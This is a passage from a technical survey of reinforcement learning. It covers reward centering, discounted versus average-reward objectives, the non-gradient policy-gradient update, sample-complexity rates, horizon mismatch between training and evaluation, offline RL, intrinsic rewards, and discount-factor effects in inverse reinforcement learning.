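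Their main test was a queue in which an agent with a limited number of servers accepts or rejects jobs with rewards of 1, 2, 4 or 8. They compared the average reward per step over 50 runs of 80,000 steps. Q-learning did at least as well with centering as without it at each discount factor. Without centering, performance got worse at high discount factors for a broad range of step sizes, whereas with centering it kept improving up to γ = 1 for a wide range of η.

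The researchers also recorded the typical size of the learned values late in training:

| Discount factor | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26.57 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 267.91 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 1,434.47 | 0.51 |

The first two rows of uncentered values imply a gain of about 2.7, so the third should be near 2,700. It is only about half that, which suggests that ordinary Q-learning's estimates were still rising toward the correct level when training ended.

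Adding a constant to every reward changed how fast ordinary Q-learning learned. With centering, the learning curves were about the same for shifts from −8 to 8. In a game of catching falling fruit, the uncentered method did well even at high discount factors until the researchers subtracted 2 from every reward. (Centering is meant only for continuing tasks, where such shifts leave the ranking of policies unchanged.)

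Centering also helped in experiments with neural networks, though these results are less extensive. On a task of swinging up a pendulum and keeping it upright, the deep Q-network algorithm (DQN) performed worse when γ rose above 0.9, but not when rewards were centered. In preliminary tests of PPO on continuing versions of six simulated-body tasks, with 10 runs each, centering slightly improved performance on every task, most clearly on the humanoid. Because these experiments compare discounted algorithms with and without centering, they show that subtracting the average reward helps, but not that removing the discount factor would.

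### An advantage of scaling

*On Average Versus Discounted Reward Temporal-Difference Learning* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 2002) had already questioned whether average-reward methods have any advantage of their own. It studies temporal-difference (TD) learning, which estimates the values of a fixed policy by bootstrapping. The learner computes values as a weighted sum of features, one of which is the same constant in every state, instead of storing a separate value for each state.

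"On Average Versus Discounted Reward Temporal-Difference Learning" (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 2002) proves that as γ approaches 1, the discounted estimates approach the average-reward ones, apart from a constant. The two methods learn in nearly the same way if the constant feature is large enough. In the discounted method, that feature has to represent the term g/(1−γ), where g is the average reward. If the feature is too small, its contribution rises slowly to this level with an ordinary step size, and all the other estimates are wrong in the meantime. The paper concludes that poor scaling may explain the advantage that earlier experiments had found for average-reward methods.

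(They state that the feature should grow like 1/(1−γ). Under their own update rule, however, the feature counts twice, once when the weight changes and once when the weight turns into a value. The right size is therefore about 1/√(1−γ), or 10 at γ = 0.99.)

Reward centering does much the same thing. If we add ĝ/(1−γ) back to every centered estimate, the error δ equals the ordinary Q-learning error. Centered Q-learning is therefore ordinary Q-learning plus a shared term, ĝ/(1−γ), that changes every estimate by ηαδ/(1−γ) on each step. At γ = 0.99 and η = 1, this shared change is 100 times as large as the ordinary update to a single estimate.

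The 2024 experiments support the 2002 argument, since a discounted method with a fast-moving shared level no longer performs worse at high discount factors. However, the proof covers only a fixed policy with linear features, not an agent that improves its policy as it learns. Scaling also doesn't change which policy maximises the discounted objective, so at γ = 0.9 a perfectly scaled learner still chooses branch B over branch C in the three-branch problem.

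### A common update that follows no gradient

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust the parameters of the policy directly, for example the weights of a neural network. Ideally, each update follows the gradient of the objective, the direction in which the score rises fastest. For the discounted total, the gradient is

E[ sum over t of γᵗ · ψ(sₜ, aₜ) · Q(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here ψ is the direction that makes the action more likely, and Q is the action's discounted value. The factor γᵗ shrinks as t grows because later decisions matter less to the discounted total from the start. Many implementations omit γᵗ because it would almost stop learning about later steps, but they keep the discounting inside Q.

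Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, prove that the result need not be the gradient of any function, although researchers have often described it as the gradient of the discounted objective. In their example, the agent moves from a first state to a second with probability p, and otherwise the episode ends. In the second state, it earns 1 with probability q and otherwise nothing, and the episode ends. The expected total reward is pq, and the expected discounted total is γpq.

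| | Slope as p rises | Slope as q rises |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | q | p |
| Discounted total | γq | γp |
| Common update | γq | p |

The common update takes one slope from each objective, and no function can have both slopes when γ is below 1. If one did, raising p from 0 to 1 while q is 0 would leave its value unchanged, and then raising q from 0 to 1 would add 1. In the other order, raising q would leave its value unchanged, and then raising p would add γ. The function would therefore have two different values at p = q = 1.

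An update that is not a gradient can still lead to good policies, but Nota and Thomas construct a case where it leads to the worst policy. The agent passes through two states and chooses action a with the same probability p in both. Rewards consistent with their calculations would make a clearly the better action. In the first state, a would give 1 and the alternative −1. In the second, a would give −2 and then 100, while the alternative would give 2 and then −100.

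With γ = 0, however, each decision gets credit only for its immediate reward. The first state pushes p up with strength 2 and the second pushes it down with strength 4, so p falls towards 0. The agent then gets a total reward of −99 instead of 99, and a first reward of −1 instead of 1. Following the true discounted gradient would raise p, because that gradient gives the second state no weight.

The example uses an extreme discount factor of 0. With these rewards, any γ above 0.01 would push p the right way, so the example disproves a general guarantee but doesn't show that such failures are common. At γ = 1, the common update is exactly the gradient of the total reward, so *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the update for smaller γ as a biased approximation of that gradient. On this view, a designer who trains with γ = 0.99 is imperfectly optimising the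 undiscounted total. Nota and Thomas reviewed the eight papers behind the algorithms in a popular code library and found only one that acknowledged leaving out the factor.

### How much data each objective needs

Theorists usually study this question with a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. Below, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ε is the error allowed in the final policy. The rates omit constants and logarithmic factors.

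In *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, Zurek and Chen analyse the most direct method, which is to estimate the transition probabilities from samples and then solve the estimated model. For discounted reward, this takes SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples. For average reward, it takes SAH/ε², where H is an upper bound on the span of the optimal bias. The span is roughly how much better off the best starting state is than the worst. They prove that no method that fixes the number of samples for each action in advance can do better by more than a constant factor.

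In the discounted rate, ε is the error in the total discounted reward, while in the average-reward rate it is the error per step. An error of ε per step adds up to about ε/(1−γ) in the discounted total. Substituting this for ε in the discounted rate gives SA/((1−γ)ε²), which is the average-reward rate with the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) in place of H.

The average-reward result in terms of H still relies on discounting. The method solves the estimated model with an effective horizon that grows with the square root of n, the number of samples for each state and action. If H and the logarithmic term are both 10, the horizon is 100 steps at n = 10,000 and 1,000 steps at n = 1,000,000. The designer must know H to set this horizon. Solving the average-reward problem directly removes the need to know H but takes SAD/ε² samples, where the diameter D is the longest expected time to travel between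 any two states under the fastest policy for that pair. D is never smaller than the span of the optimal bias and can be much larger.

These rates describe how the required number of samples grows, but the number needed for the guarantee is far larger than a designer would want to collect. With the theorem's constant, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 per step in the same example takes about 6 billion samples for every state and action.

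Q-learning stores no model, and its guarantees for average reward are weaker. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (Jiao, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses ordinary Q-learning with scheduled changes to the discount factor and step size. The lazy version of Q-learning by Chen and colleagues has a better rate in ε but needs a stronger assumption.

| Method | Assumption about the environment | Samples for a policy within ε of the best gain |
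|---|---|---|
| Zurek and Chen, with discounting | weakly communicating, H known | SAH/ε² |
| Zurek and Chen, direct | communicating | SAD/ε² |
| Chen and colleagues | one state reachable from everywhere under every policy | SA · 2⁶ᴷ/ε² |
| Jiao and colleagues | weakly communicating | SAH⁵/ε⁵ |

Halving ε multiplies the number of samples required by 4 in the first three rows and by 32 in the last. Jiao and colleagues can estimate the best gain with only SAH³/ε³ samples, without finding a policy that achieves it. In the third row, K is the longest expected time to reach the special state under any policy. If K is 10, the factor 2⁶ᴷ is about 10¹⁸, so the constant is very large despite the good rate in ε.

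In *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options*, Saha, Deb and colleagues (2026) extend such guarantees to actions that last many steps, such as walking to the next hallway. The algorithm's squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/k after k updates, so reaching an error of ε also takes roughly 1/ε² updates. The researchers assume that every policy for choosing among these long actions produces a single recurrent class of states, and that the process can stay in any state for another step.

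*Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (Tian, Paschalidis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of samples needed to estimate a fixed policy's values under average reward can grow with the square of a condition number, as it does in discounted TD learning. The condition number measures how hard the values are to estimate from experience. In earlier average-reward analyses that allow a separate value for each state, the number of samples grew with the fourth power, so a condition number of 10 contributed a factor of 10,000 instead of 100.

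Their algorithm removes the free constant by requiring the values to average zero over the states the policy visits. The update then contains a product of two averages. Estimating both from the same sample would bias the product, so the algorithm runs two independent copies of the process and estimates one average from each. The proof assumes that the policy keeps visiting every state and that these visits are not periodic.

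None of these average-reward guarantees covers environments where a mistake can permanently lower the attainable gain. In the machine without repairs, the best gain depends on the state, so a single running average can't represent it. Yu and Heidt give the learner a map of which states each action can lead to, without the probabilities. Their algorithm uses the map to divide the environment into regions where the agent can move freely, and runs RVI Q-learning inside each. It then treats the choice between staying in a region and leaving it as a separate problem, which ordinary Q-learning can solve. The machine's "good" and "ruined" states are separate regions with gains of 2 and 0, so the agent learns to stay in "good".

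Yu and Heidt prove that, with probability 1, the algorithm finds a policy with the best gain in finite time, but they do not say how long this takes. The learner may need several runs, because an agent that has ruined its only machine can learn nothing more about how a good one behaves.

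## Training for one horizon and judging by another

Every algorithm in the previous section optimises one objective, but designers often judge the finished policy by a different one. For example, a company might want a warehouse robot to work well for years, but train it with a discount factor of 0.99 and test it in runs of 1,000 steps. The training objective is the discounted total reward, while the company's evaluation objective is something like the long-run average reward. The test measures a third quantity, the total reward over 1,000 steps, which is at best an estimate of the evaluation objective.

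In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) used various discount factors below 1 to train simulated bodies to move, then judged every policy by its undiscounted total reward over 1,000 new episodes.

### Scoring each branch by the other objectives

In the three-branch problem, each objective has its own best branch. Scoring each of these branches by all three objectives shows how much a mismatch can cost:

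| Training objective | Branch it selects | Total up to h = 5 | Discounted total, γ = 0.9 | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline of 5 | A | 6 of 6 | 16.2 of 59.0 | 2 of 11 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.9 | B | 0 of 6 | 59.0 of 59.0 | 10 of 11 |
| Long-run average | C | 0 of 6 | 58.5 of 59.0 | 11 of 11 |

Branch C earns none of a possible 6 by a deadline of 5 steps, and branch A earns 2 of a possible 11 per step in the long run. These shortfalls occur even though each agent found the exact best branch for its training objective, so more data or a better algorithm would only make the same choice more reliable.

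An optimisation failure can produce the same score. An agent trained on the long-run average might stop learning too early and settle on B, scoring 10 out of a possible 11, the same as an agent trained perfectly with γ = 0.9. To tell the two cases apart, the designer can also score each policy by the objective it was trained on. The perfectly trained γ = 0.9 agent gets the highest possible score on its training objective, so its shortfall on the long-run average comes entirely from the mismatch between the two objectives.

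When an agent is trained on one objective and judged by another, worse training can lead to a better result. An agent trained for a deadline of 5 that picks B by mistake scores 0 instead of 6 on its training objective, but its long-run average reward is 10 instead of 2.

A short test can also mislead. Suppose the designer wants the best long-run average and trains for it, and the agent chooses C. In a 10-step test, C earns 44 and B earns 50, so the designer might wrongly conclude that the training needs fixing. In a 100-step test, C earns 1,034 and B earns 950.

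### Why a shorter training horizon can help

Despite these losses, an agent that learns from limited data can do better on the evaluation objective if it plans with a lower discount factor than the one used to evaluate it.

Suppose an agent can give up a reward of 2 now for a single attempt to unlock an extra reward of 1 on every later step. The designer judges with γ = 0.99, so success is worth 99. The attempt succeeds with probability 1%, which makes it worth 0.99 on average, so the agent should decline. But the agent must estimate this probability from 20 recorded attempts, which have an 18% chance of including at least one success. If they do, the agent estimates the probability at 5% or more. If it plans with γ = 0.99, it then values the attempt at 4.95 or more and wrongly makes it. If it plans with γ = 0.9, success is worth only 9, and the agent makes this mistake only if the records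 contain at least five successes.

The lower discount factor would do worse, however, if the true probability were 5%, in which case the agent should make the attempt. With γ = 0.9 it would almost always decline, but with γ = 0.99 it would decline only if the records contained no success, which would happen 36% of the time.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, turned this trade-off into a theorem. An agent estimates the transition probabilities from n samples of every action in every state, and computes the best policy for the estimated model with a discount factor γ. The designer judges that policy in the real environment with a discount factor γₑ, which is at least as high. The planning loss is how far the policy falls short of the best possible score, from the starting state where the gap is largest. If the agent knows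 the rewards and they lie between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ R · [1/(1−γₑ) − 1/(1−γ)] + 2R/(1−γ)² · √( ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n )

S and A are again the numbers of states and actions, and N is the number of policies that are optimal at γ, with the known rewards, for at least one set of transition probabilities.

The proof follows the two ways in which the agent can go wrong:

1. Scoring a policy with γ instead of γₑ never raises its score, since no reward is negative, and lowers it by at most the first term.
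2. Judged with γ, the agent's policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the estimated model's largest error about any candidate policy. The factor of two is there because the model may overrate the policy the agent picks and underrate the best one.
3. That error shrinks as n grows. It increases with the number of candidates N, because one of many policies is more likely to look good by luck. It also increases with the effective horizon, because errors about single steps add up.

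The first term grows as γ falls below γₑ. The second grows with γ and is largest when data are scarce. Their sum is often smallest at an intermediate value of γ.

### How γ limits the choice of policies

At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, so without ties exactly one policy can be optimal, whatever the transitions are. As γ rises, more policies can be optimal under some set of transitions, and every policy that could be optimal at a lower γ still can be. With 10 states and 2 actions there are 1,024 policies, and at least 256 of them can be optimal when γ is close enough to 1, unless every state offers the same maximum reward.

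Jiang and colleagues show that none drops out by slowing the environment down. If the state stays the same with probability 10/11 on each step and otherwise changes as before, the original transition happens once every 11 steps on average. With γ = 0.99, every policy in the slowed environment has exactly ten times the value it has in the original with γ = 0.9. The policies therefore rank the same in both, so any policy that can be optimal at 0.9 can also be optimal at 0.99.

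The underlying problem is overfitting. A flexible model with too little data fits noise as well as real patterns, and restricting the model can make it more accurate on new cases. Lowering γ similarly restricts the agent's choice of policies.

### How much the bound says

The theorem's general shape is much more useful than its numbers. For γ = 0.9, γₑ = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, the first term is 100 − 10 = 90. No policy can have a value above 100, so the theorem guarantees very little even with unlimited data. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes this term as usually very loose in practice. In the three-branch problem, where rewards go up to 11, the term is 990, but an agent that plans with γ = 0.9 and chooses B loses 84.6 of a possible 1,035.6.

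But some problems come close to the bound. Suppose an agent must choose between a reward of 1 on each of the next seven steps and nothing afterward, or nothing for seven steps and then 1 per step forever. An agent trained at γ = 0.9 values the early rewards at 5.2 and the later ones at 4.8, so it takes the early ones. Judged at γ = 0.99, they are worth 6.8 and 93.2, so the agent loses 86.4 by its choice. A designer who knows nothing about when rewards arrive cannot rule out a loss of this size.

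The second term is also very conservative. With 10 states, 2 actions, 95% confidence and N set to its maximum of 1,024, the sum of the two terms is smallest at an effective horizon of 10 steps when n is about 11,000. The best effective horizon doesn't reach 100 steps until there are about 1.1 million samples of every action in every state. The theorem explains why a lower γ might help, but a designer needs experiments to choose the value.

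### The experiment on 1,000 random problems

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action could lead to any of five randomly chosen states, and the average rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent estimated the transitions and rewards from 5, 10, 20 or 50 records of random behaviour, each 10 steps long. It then planned with each of eleven discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and the researchers evaluated every policy in the real problem with γ = 0.99. They repeated this with 1,000 data sets for each problem and each amount of data.

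The best planning discount factor γ was on average between 0.4 and 0.65. It rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every individual problem, but stayed far below 0.99. In one plotted example, the loss was U-shaped, with its lowest point at an intermediate γ.

These problems suit short horizons unusually well. Each action leads to one of five states at random, so it barely affects where the agent will be a few steps later, and an agent that ignores the distant future loses little. The three-branch problem, by contrast, has no randomness in its paths, so the agent learns everything about a branch from one trip down it, and lowering γ can only do harm.

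The same trade-off appears when the agent has a perfect simulator but too little computing time. In another experiment, the agent planned by sampling possible futures from the simulator, in a task whose episodes usually last hundreds of steps. It did best when it looked a limited number of steps ahead, and that number grew as the number of sampled futures rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

To choose γ without knowing the real environment, Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts. They planned on two parts with each candidate γ and scored the resulting policies on a model estimated from the third, always with γ = 0.99. With scores averaged over the three possible splits, this method picked discount factors that did nearly as well as the best fixed one at every amount of data, which no single fixed value did. The method can still favour short-sighted policies, because a model estimated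 from a small sample tends to contain less randomness than the real environment. The designer has to state the evaluation objective first, because the method uses it to score the policies.

### A lower discount factor as a penalty on values

Many learning algorithms estimate values directly and never build a model. Amit and colleagues show that, for several of these algorithms, lowering the discount factor is the same as adding a penalty on large value estimates. The proof rearranges the usual error, where v is the current estimate and v′ is the estimate for the next state:

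r + γv′ − v = (γ/γₑ) · [ (γₑ/γ)·r + γₑv′ − v − ((γₑ−γ)/γ)·v ]

The left side is the error with the lower discount factor γ. The bracket contains the error with the higher discount factor γₑ, but with larger rewards and an extra term that pulls v towards zero. With γ = 0.9 and γₑ = 0.99, the rewards are 1.1 times as large, the learning steps are 10/11 as large, and the pull is 0.1v, which is what a penalty of 0.05v² would produce. Scaling all the rewards doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the penalty accounts for the difference in behaviour.

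Penalties like this are called regularisation and are a standard remedy for overfitting. The equivalence also works in reverse. If a designer keeps γ at 0.99 but adds a penalty of 0.05v², the agent behaves as if the discount factor were 0.9, which shortens its effective horizon from 100 steps to 10.

The penalty applies to a state each time it appears in the data, so it has little effect on rarely visited states and none on states that never appear. Amit and colleagues therefore expected a lower γ to help most when the data cover the states evenly, and small grid experiments supported this. A lower γ also helped more when data were scarce and when the agent took a long time to move between parts of the grid, so that a short record represented the whole grid poorly.

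In experiments with simulated bodies, the agents had at most 200,000 steps of experience. At that limit, discount factors around 0.99 did best, and with less experience lower ones were generally better. The results varied widely between tasks. A standard penalty on the value network's weights sometimes did better than a lower discount factor and sometimes worse, so a designer who only wants to prevent overfitting should try both.

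### Learning from fixed data

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try out actions itself. This is common where experiments are expensive or dangerous. If the agent overestimates the value of an action missing from the records, it cannot correct the error by testing that action.

Hu and colleagues tested three offline algorithms on simulated walking and hopping robots. They used 50 records of moderately good behaviour and added up to 100 fragments of random behaviour. They compared the usual discount factor of 0.99 with a lower one, which was 0.95 in most cases and 0.9 for two of the algorithms on the hopper. Each cell in the table gives the score with 0.99 and then the score with the lower factor, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100.

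| Robot and data | BCQ | TD3+BC | COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, clean | 59.6, 51.5 | 62.0, 52.2 | 26.1, 65.5 |
| Walker2d, 100 noisy records | 18.6, 52.1 | 2.1, 46.6 | 13.3, 70.7 |
| Hopper, clean | 52.8, 40.3 | 52.5, 51.0 | 1.5, 53.5 |
| Hopper, 100 noisy records | 1.0, 41.6 | 1.5, 46.3 | 1.3, 52.3 |

On clean data, the lower discount factor reduced the scores of BCQ and TD3+BC by 1.5 to 12.5 points. With 100 noisy records, the agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99 failed almost completely, except for BCQ on the walker, while the scores with the lower value hardly changed. COMBO did better with the lower value even on clean data. It also trains on experience generated by a model it has learned, and Hu and colleagues point out that this experience is usually noisy. On a third robot, a running one, the discount factor made little difference. Each result is an average over only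 three training runs, but the largest differences are far bigger than the variation between runs.

They also give a second explanation for why a low γ helps offline. Suppose an adversary can move the agent to any state it likes with probability ε on each step. An agent that prepares for the worst values an action at

r + γ · [ (1−ε) · E[v(s′)] + ε · (value of the worst state) ]

The last term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice. The rest is ordinary planning with a discount factor of (1−ε)γ, which is 0.9 when γ = 0.99 and ε = 1/11. An agent with γ = 0.9 therefore behaves like an agent with γ = 0.99 that expects a disaster about once every 11 steps.

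The pessimism that comes with a low γ can replace other precautions. On a simulated task in which a robot hand manipulates a pen, an algorithm with no other safeguard for offline data scored 3.6 with γ = 0.99 and 97.1 with γ = 0.95. But a single γ makes the agent equally cautious everywhere, including in situations that the data cover well. Hu and colleagues say this is why a low γ alone does not match the best offline methods.

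### When the agent cannot see everything

A shorter horizon may also help an agent that sees only part of the state. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) split the planning loss into the loss from planning with a shorter horizon in a perfect model and the further loss from planning in an imperfect one. The first loss is zero if actions do not influence what happens next. For example, a shop whose recommendations today do not affect tomorrow's customers loses nothing by planning with γ = 0.

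One experiment used 10,000 random problems with 10 states each and made groups of states look the same to the agent. The fewer states the agent could tell apart, the lower the Blackwell threshold tended to be. When all ten looked the same, even γ = 0 was high enough.

That last result relies on the simplifying assumption that all the states behind an observation are equally likely, whatever the agent has been doing. Suppose that a machine is either fresh or worn and the agent cannot tell which. Running it fast gives a reward of 3 if it is fresh and 1 if it is worn, and always leaves it worn. Running it slowly gives 1.8 if it is fresh and 0 if it is worn, and always leaves it fresh. If both conditions are equally likely, running fast gives an average reward of 2 and running slowly gives 0.9. But each action also determines the machine's next condition, so an agent that always runs it fast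 soon has a worn machine and gets 1 per step, while one that always runs it slowly soon has a fresh machine and gets 1.8.

Lefebvre and Durand also trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, using five discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise. Without noise, 0.98 worked best. With moderate noise, a lower discount factor could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. The experiment covered one simple task with ten agents per setting, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

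In a second paper from the same year, *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP*, they consider influences that the agent can observe but not control, such as the arrival of patients at a hospital during a pandemic. Error in the agent's model of these influences adds to the bound on the planning loss a term proportional to the product of γ/(1−γ), the size of the error and how much the influences matter. The paper suggests letting the discount factor vary, so that the agent looks further ahead in situations it can predict well.

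### Giving a limited agent a different reward

Rewards can also differ between training and evaluation. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) give the designer and the agent each a reward function and a rule for adding up rewards over time. In the optimal reward problem, the designer looks for the agent reward function whose resulting behaviour scores highest under the designer's own. If the candidates include the designer's reward function, the best candidate does at least as well as that function.

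Sorg and colleagues tested an agent that looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. Whenever it eats one, another appears in a different corridor. The designer wants the agent to eat as many worms per step as possible in the long run, but the agent plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. When the worm is further away than that, no action looks better than any other and the agent wanders at random. The researchers added a reward for actions the agent had not taken recently, which made it search systematically.

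The agent never needs to look more than 8 steps ahead to find a worm, so the added reward brought no benefit at planning depths of 8 or more. No reward could help at a depth of 0, because the agent did not plan at all. At depths between these, the added reward helped a great deal. At some depths, an agent with the added reward did as well as one without it that looked two steps further ahead.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues studied an agent that could plan arbitrarily far ahead but could see a worm only when standing on it. Over 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded only for eating found 1.1 worms on average, because it kept predicting food where it had found some before and got stuck. An agent that moved at random found 60.5. The best reward function they found gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions not taken recently, and with it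 the agent found 408.7. The agent planned with γ = 0.99 throughout, and Singh and colleagues stress that this discount factor is not part of the designer's score, which is the number of worms.

In another of their experiments, boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's life. After that, every closed box contained food. The best reward function also gave a small reward for opening boxes. By the time the food appeared, the agent had learned where the boxes were and how to open them, so the added reward served the same purpose as a very long horizon.

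Such a reward function suits an agent with a particular limitation. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limitations gains nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's. If the designer later gives the agent better sensors or more planning time, a reward that mostly favours novelty may hold it back. Similarly, once there are enough data, a low discount factor only makes the agent short-sighted. A designer who deliberately introduces a mismatch should therefore recheck it whenever the agent or its data improve.

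### What an evaluation has to state

Training and evaluation can use different horizons, on purpose or by accident, so a test result is hard to interpret unless the evaluator says which horizon the designer cares about. For example, a report that the agent "achieved 90% of the optimum" could be true of branch B under the average-reward objective, even though B earns nothing by a deadline of 5.

The evaluator should also report the length of the test, because a short test can favour the policy with the lower long-run average, as with branches B and C. In noisy tasks, the difference takes even longer to detect.

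The worm-hunting agents' results show how much the length of a run can matter. In the 10,000-step runs, the agent rewarded only for eating found about 0.0001 worms per step. In their earlier paper, Sorg and colleagues ran the same kind of agent for 200,000 steps, and its rate was less than a tenth of that, because it found a worm or two and then got stuck. The random agent found about 0.006 worms per step at both lengths. The agent with the best added reward found 0.041 per step in the shorter runs and 0.075 in the longer ones. The ranking of the three agents stayed the same, but the best agent's lead over the random one nearly doubled in the longer runs.

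Finally, the evaluator has to say whether anything after the end of the test matters. If it does, the evaluator can let the run continue past the announced end or add a value for the final state, as in the machine example. Without either change, an agent that harvests the machine on the last step outscores one that leaves it in working order.

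## Inferring a designer's goals when the horizon is unknown

Some designers can demonstrate good behaviour but cannot write down a reward function that leads to it. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes which actions a person takes in each state and looks for a reward function that would explain them. Any reward function that reproduces the behaviour is enough to copy the person's skill, but the inferred rewards have to be right if the aim is to find out what the person wants.

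The algorithm needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people get from rewards to actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses the three most common ones. In the first, the person takes only optimal actions. In the second, called Boltzmann rationality, the person sometimes takes worse actions, and the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the action's value, as in Q-learning, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. In the third, the person maximises discounted reward plus a bonus for randomness. All three models contain a discount factor, so an observer who doesn't know the person's discount factor has to assume one.

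### One choice, several explanations

Suppose someone in the three-branch problem picks B. An observer who knows all the payments can infer that the person may have a deadline of 6 to 15 steps, or a discount factor between about 0.585 and 10/11, but is not maximising the long-run average, which would favour C.

Now suppose the observer knows the delays and that B yields a reward of 10 per step, but not what A and C yield. The choice of B then limits the other two rewards, and the limits depend on the assumed objective. Under discounting, for example, C can yield at most 10/γ.

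| Assumed objective | Most that A can pay per step | Most that C can pay per step |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline of 10 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| γ = 0.9 | 7.29 | 11.11 |
| γ = 0.99 | 9.70 | 10.10 |
| Long-run average | 10 | 10 |

The true reward for C is 11. An observer who assumes γ = 0.99 or the long-run average underestimates it, because they mistake a short horizon for a lack of interest in what C offers. If they assume the long-run average and train an agent to maximize it using the inferred rewards, the agent has no reason to prefer C.

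If the observer knows none of the payments, every discount factor is possible. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for all the reward functions under which a person's policy is optimal:

r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − p(s, a)

V can be any function of the state. The penalty p is 0 for actions the person takes and 0 or more for actions the person never takes. For any γ the observer picks, the formula yields reward functions that fit the person's behavior. One of them is 0 everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

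### What stays undetermined at a known discount factor

Even with unlimited data and the right γ, optimal behaviour shows only which actions are optimal. Skalse and Abate prove that reward functions with the same optimal actions can rank the other policies differently, except in an environment with one state and two actions. This matters if an agent trained on the inferred rewards cannot carry out the best policy.

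A person who makes mistakes gives away more, because the frequency of a mistake depends on how bad it is. Under both noisy models, the candidates that remain differ in only two ways. An observer can move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the expected reward. The other freedom is potential shaping, which adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Along a path, the discounted additions cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁), for example, and the second subtracts γΦ(s₁) again. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, which is the same for every policy from that start. All the remaining candidates therefore rank the policies in the same order as the true reward function, provided that the transitions and the discount factor stay the same.

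### How a small change in γ can reverse a choice

Suppose that a person can either take a reward of 1 now, or wait and receive 1.2 on the next step. Nothing follows in either case. With γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 1.08, so the person usually waits. If Φ is 3 or 10 in the waiting state and 0 elsewhere, potential shaping gives two more reward functions:

| Reward for waiting, then on the next step | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.91 | Value at γ = 0.99 |
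|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 1.2 | 1.08 | 1.092 | 1.188 |
| 2.7, then −1.8 | 1.08 | 1.062 | 0.918 |
| 9, then −8.8 | 1.08 | 0.992 | 0.288 |

Taking the reward at once is worth 1 under all three reward functions. At γ = 0.9, they all predict the same behaviour, including how often a person who chooses noisily fails to wait. But an agent trained with γ = 0.99 waits under the first reward function and takes the immediate reward under the other two. Under the third, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.91 is enough to make the agent switch from waiting to taking the immediate reward.

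With a new discount factor γ′, the additions no longer cancel. They leave (γ − γ′) times the discounted sum of Φ over the states the agent visits after the first. A large enough Φ can make this remainder outweigh the true rewards, however small the difference between the discount factors.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises for any two different discount factors, in any environment where the agent's actions affect what happens next. They measure the distance between two reward functions from 0, when both rank policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Reward functions that fit the same behaviour at one discount factor can be up to 1 apart at another.

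An observer can also assume the wrong discount factor. Suppose that the person's true rewards are 9 for waiting and −8.8 afterwards, and that their discount factor is 0.91. Waiting is worth 0.992 to them, so they slightly prefer to take the 1. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can explain this perfectly with a reward of 0 for waiting and about 1.102 afterwards. But at the person's real discount factor, those rewards make waiting worth 1.003, so an agent trained on them would wait. Skalse and Abate prove that, however small the error in γ, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one. An error in β is harmless by comparison, since it only multiplies all the rewards by a positive constant.

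These are worst cases over all possible reward functions. Few people have preferences best described by a reward of 9 followed by one of −8.8, and an algorithm that favours simple explanations would avoid such rewards. Skalse and Abate discuss limiting the candidates to simple or sparse reward functions, which can help if the true one is likely to be among them.

The inferred rewards also remain useful with the discount factor the observer assumed. In the last example, an agent trained on them with γ = 0.9 takes the 1, as the person usually does. Under Boltzmann rationality, this holds in general as long as the environment stays the same. The risk comes from reusing the rewards with another discount factor or in another environment.

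### People who do not discount geometrically

If people discount hyperbolically, no value of γ describes them correctly. The gym-goer from the earlier example buys a membership, which has a reward of −1, and then goes home. An observer who assumes geometric discounting, optimal behaviour and a reward of 0 for going home has to conclude that buying a membership has a reward of at least 0.

In their work on non-exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate analyse noisy versions of the resolute, naïve and sophisticated agents in tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps. For the naïve and sophisticated agents, the undetermined part of the reward is again a kind of potential shaping. It has no simple formula, and an observer has to compute it by working backwards from the end of the task. Skalse and Abate leave the exact characterisation for the resolute agent open, because its behaviour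 can depend on the time.

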